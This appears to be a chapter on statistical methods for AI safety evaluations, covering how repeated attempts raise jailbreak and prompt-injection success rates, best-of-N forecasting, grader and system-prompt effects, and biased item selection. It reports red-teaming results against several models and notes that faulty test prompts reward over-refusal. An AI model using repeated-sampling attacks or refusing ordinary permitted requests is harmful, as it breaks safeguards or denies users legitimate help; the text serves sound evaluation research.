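Repetition helps an attacker much more if every prompt fails occasionally than if a few prompts always fail, as the earlier example of an 83% refusal rate showed. If every prompt fails 2% of the time, about 64% of prompts will fail at least once in 50 attempts. If 2% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, the figure stays at 2%. The middle row below shows an intermediate case, in which the prompts' failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 4.9.

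| How the 2% is spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally over all prompts | 2% | 18% | 64% | 100% |
| Unevenly (Beta distribution) | 2% | 11% | 22% | 42% |
| All on 2% of the prompts | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

For a given single-attempt rate, the top and bottom rows show the extremes of the any-of-five rate. If a reader knows only that B's single-attempt rate is 7%, its any-of-five rate could be anywhere from 7% to 30%, which is too wide a range for most comparisons.

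Published results show the effect of uneven vulnerability across targets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI model reads. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every target had been equally vulnerable, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. A simple mix of targets fits much better. If 37% of targets resisted every attack and each attempt on the others had a 7.5% chance of success, the rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Under that mix, attempts beyond 100 would add almost no successes, but other mixes could fit the same three figures and predict more successes at 1,000 attempts.

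Chouldechova and colleagues also showed that temperature can change the any-of-k rate without changing the average. They gave 100 harmful prompts to Llama 2 13B Chat and drew 49 responses per prompt at each of 49 sampling settings. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Raising the temperature made many prompts less likely to succeed, but it moved others from almost no chance of success to a small one. A prompt whose success rate rises from 0% to 5% has little effect on the average, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts rises from 0% to 92%.

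Repetition can also make a sophisticated attack look more effective than it is. A large study compared 17 attack methods, with about 50 attempts each, against a baseline of one attempt with the plain request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline succeeded on 31% of 160 requests and the best attack on 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The 88% and 83% come from different graders, so they are not exactly comparable. Repetition may not explain the whole increase from 31% to 83%, because this model's single-attempt rate also rose with temperature in a related experiment.

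### Predicting the rate for more attempts

An evaluator who has n runs of each prompt can estimate the any-of-k rate for any k up to n. For each prompt, the unbiased estimate is the chance that k runs drawn without replacement from its n runs include at least one failure. For a prompt on which A failed two of five runs, the any-of-two estimate is 1 − (3/5 × 2/4) = 70%. Using the observed 40% failure rate directly gives 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 64%, and this method underestimates the any-of-two rate on average.

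Larger values of k require a model of how success rates vary across prompts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why the success rate over a whole test rises much more slowly than the rate for a single prompt. On any one prompt, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially as k grows. But the prompts that have not yet succeeded are increasingly those least likely to succeed, so their share of the test shrinks only as a power of k. The exception in their jailbreak data was Llama 3 8B, for which the success rate rose faster. Every prompt succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of prompts with very low success rates to slow the rise.

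Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecast. They fit a Beta distribution to the prompts' success probabilities. After many attempts N, the share of prompts that have never succeeded is then roughly proportional to N^(−α). If R is the observed any-of-n rate, the forecast is

any-of-N rate = 1 − (1 − R) × (n/N)^α

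Making ten times as many attempts reduces the share of unbroken prompts by only 21% when α = 0.1, but by 90% when α = 1. Rankings can therefore reverse as the number of attempts increases. In tests on GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method had a lower success rate than another after a single attempt but a higher one by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, its success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the other method. The ranking of two AI models under the same attack could reverse in the same way.

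Feng, Liu and colleagues used 100 attempts per prompt to predict the rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Putting each prompt's observed rate into the formula instead gave an average error of 12 points, mainly because this method assumes that a prompt with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed. Their proposed confidence interval reflects uncertainty in α but treats R as exact, so it is too narrow for claims about harmful requests outside the test.

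A mixed-effects model can make the same kind of forecast, because it estimates how much prompts vary. Without an item-by-model term, though, it will usually understate the spread for a particular AI model and so overstate the any-of-k rate. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, links the same forecast to item response theory, but standard item response models have no such term and so share this weakness. If a developer has published only one rate and no results for individual prompts, no analysis can convert that rate to a different number of attempts.

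### When the mix of categories reverses a ranking

Suppose another evaluator grades 1,000 logged responses from each of A and B. The two models have different users, so the logs contain different mixes of requests.

| Category | A's passes | B's passes |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 160 of 200 (80%) | 680 of 800 (85%) |
| Weapons | 776 of 800 (97%) | 198 of 200 (99%) |
| All | 936 of 1,000 (93.6%) | 878 of 1,000 (87.8%) |

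B does better in both categories, but A is ahead overall by 5.8 percentage points. This reversal, called *Simpson's paradox*, happens because most of B's requests are in the category where both models do worse. If the responses are independent, A's lead is 4.5 standard errors from zero, so a significance test would strongly support the wrong conclusion.

The evaluator can fix the comparison by applying the same category weights to both models. With equal weights, A's rate is 88.5% and B's is 92.0%. Any other shared weights would also put B ahead, because B leads in each category. The 3.5-point gap has a standard error of 1.6 points, up from 1.3 for the raw gap, because A's 200 copyright responses now count for half of its score. In a logistic regression with a fixed term for category, B's estimated odds of passing are about 1.5 times A's.

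A random effect for each item would not be enough here, because the regression assumes that these effects are unrelated to which AI model received the item, which is false in these logs. If no item appears in both logs, the regression will attribute much of the difference in difficulty to the models. Category terms solve this only if the requests within each category are about equally hard in both logs. If they are not, the evaluator needs calibrated items, as in the item response comparison of C and D, or a new test that gives both models the same items. Reweighting can't help with a category that only one model received.

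When each model leads in a different category, the ranking depends on how the categories are weighted, even if both models answered the same items. In the original test, B leads by 40 percentage points on each of families 17, 18 and 20, and A leads by 40 on family 19. If users sent requests like family 19 more than three times as often as each of the other three kinds, A would be the safer model for them. Weights should therefore come from evidence about use, or from a judgement about how much harm each kind of failure would do.

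Comparing one AI model's pass rates across risk categories is harder still. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that a test may contain beginner-level prompts on one risk and graduate-level prompts on another. A lower pass rate on weapons than on copyright could mean only that the weapons prompts were more persuasive. Item response theory can show that a model is unusually weak on weapons compared with other models, but it can't show that weapons requests are harder to refuse in general. To show that, evaluators need prompts sampled from real use or matched in some other way.

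### Prompts that are not harmful

Some prompts shouldn't be in the test. In the 160-prompt study of 17 attacks, plain requests succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the AI model, and more than 80% of the time in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy, answering two would clearly comply with it, and the other seven were borderline. Many of these prompts asked whether the model *could* do something prohibited, without asking it to do so.

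A model that answers such questions sensibly gets a worse safety score than one that refuses them, so the test rewards over-refusal. The evaluator can fix this without new runs by removing the faulty prompts and recalculating every model's score. Item response theory can help find them. If generally safer models fail a prompt more often than less safe ones, the prompt's estimated discrimination will be negative. Programs that allow only positive values will probably estimate it near zero. A person still has to read the prompt and decide whether it is faulty.

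### Different graders, prompts and settings

Changing the grader can reverse a ranking. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based grader gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while an AI grader gave 64% and 36%. In another study, a grader that searched for fixed phrases found no successes against any AI model, while a different grader found success rates of up to 43% for the same attack.

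The number of gradings and the grader's temperature can also change the measured attack success rate. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) found that requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten, instead of one out of one, lowered attack success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, though on only ten prompts. The requirement made no difference at a grader temperature of 0. An evaluator who has kept the responses can relabel them all with one set of graders, without any new runs, and then use human labels to correct for grading errors that differ between models.

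Differences in how the AI models were run are harder to correct for. VentureBeat lists prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. On a system with a graphical interface and extended thinking, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Someone comparing Opus 4.6 with a rival could choose any of these figures.

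Extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it answers, can also change the gap between two models. Anthropic measured attack success rates without safeguards. With extended thinking, the rates were 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 5. Without it, they were 17.8% and 4.3%. Comparing Opus 4.8 without thinking to Opus 5 with thinking would therefore understate the improvement for users of extended thinking.

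System prompts have similar effects. Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved how Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. If an evaluator compares one company's product with another company's bare model, the effect of such instructions will be mistaken for a property of the first model. Whether the evaluator should include the instructions depends on the claim. Users of the product need the result with them, while businesses that build on the bare model need the result without them.

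If an evaluator tested model A only with a system prompt and model B only without one, neither regression nor item response theory can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompt. Only a new experiment can separate them. When both models have been tested with and without the prompt, a mixed-effects regression with a model-by-prompt interaction term can estimate the difference between the models in each setting.

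Many comparisons between companies mislead even when the error bars are right. In 2026, VentureBeat compared how four developers report prompt injection results. Anthropic had published results for four kinds of use, some of them at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. OpenAI had published a single score on an internal test, and Meta had used a public benchmark with 97 tasks. Google had published no such result for its Gemini 3 models. These figures can't be used to rank the four companies, no matter how many attempts each figure is based on.

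### Missing and failed responses

Runs can end without a usable response because the software crashes, a time limit expires or an outside filter blocks the request. Evaluators often drop these runs, which is harmless only if the missing responses would have passed as often as the others.

Suppose harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals, and a time limit cuts off 40 of A's 55 failures. Dropping them leaves 445 passes out of 460, which raises A's pass rate from 89% to 96.7%, above B's 93%. An evaluator who doesn't know what the missing responses contained can still calculate that A's rate is between 89%, if all 40 were failures, and 97%, if all were passes. B's rate falls within that range, so the evaluator can't tell which model passed more often. Sampling error would widen the range further.

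A mixed-effects model or an item response theory model can correct for some missing data. If the software crashed more often on hard prompts, but for reasons unrelated to whether the response would have passed, a well-specified model accounts for this by estimating how difficult each prompt is, while a plain average does not. When a run is missing because of the response itself, as when it exceeds the time limit, none of these methods can recover the result from the remaining data without further assumptions. The evaluator has to rerun those prompts with a longer limit.

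Graders also sometimes receive empty responses. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study whose grader labelled outputs as harmful when they contained only an end-of-text marker. The researchers filtered these out. An evaluator should decide before the test how to score empty outputs and blocked requests, and should publish the number of each. A block by an outside filter is a pass for the whole product but does not show how the AI model alone would have responded.

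### Items that an earlier model failed

Test designers often keep the items that current AI models fail. Stanford AIMS Lab describes *adversarial filtering*, which selects items that are difficult for a particular model, and DynaBench, a project in which people write items that fool current models. Both methods bias comparisons between the model used for selection and any other model.

Comparisons can mislead when they use items selected for their extreme results. Some of those results were partly luck, so a repeat will on average be less extreme, an effect called *regression to the mean*. Suppose an evaluator runs A once on each of the 100 invented prompts and keeps those it fails as a new test. If the recorded pass rates are the true ones, A will fail about 11 prompts: six of the 15 that it passes 60% of the time, and all five in family 20. A's score on the new test is 0% by construction,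 but if the evaluator runs it on those prompts again, it will pass about a third of them. A developer who released the unchanged model under a new name could report an improvement from 0% to 33%.

B would pass about 58% of these prompts, which looks like a huge improvement over A's original 0%. Fresh runs of A reduce the gap to 25 percentage points, still far larger than the four-point gap on the full test. A different bias remains because the evaluator chose prompts on which A is weak, and B has different weaknesses.

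Selecting prompts that B fails would reverse the ranking. B would fail about seven of the 100 prompts in a single run, four in family 19 and three in family 20. In fresh runs on those seven, A would pass 34% and B 29%. New models are usually tested on prompts that older models failed, and rarely the reverse, so this bias tends to make later models look better. Training a new model on the published prompts can add to the effect, because the test then no longer measures how the model treats unfamiliar requests.

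Rerunning the earlier model removes the regression to the mean but not the bias from choosing prompts on which that model is weak. An evaluator who still has the prompts that A passed can remove both by rerunning both models on the 11 failed prompts and a random sample of the other 89, then weighting the two groups by their shares of the original test. B's expected result is 0.11 × 58% + 0.89 × 97%, which recovers its true rate of 93%, and the same calculation recovers A's 89%.

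A mixed-effects model can make a similar correction if its data include A's original results on all 100 prompts. If the evaluator kept only the failures, the data don't show how often A passed, so the model can't correct for the selection.

Item response theory needs particular care when a test keeps only items that a particular model failed. *Toward a Unified Framework for Data-Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how evaluators score new models with item difficulties estimated from other models. If those difficulties are estimated from the same failures used to select the items, they will be too high, and a new model that passes the items will get too high a score. Estimating them from fresh responses avoids this, but the model whose failures were used to select the items will still be at a disadvantage. If the discarded items are gone,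 a fair comparison needs new items chosen without looking at either model's results.
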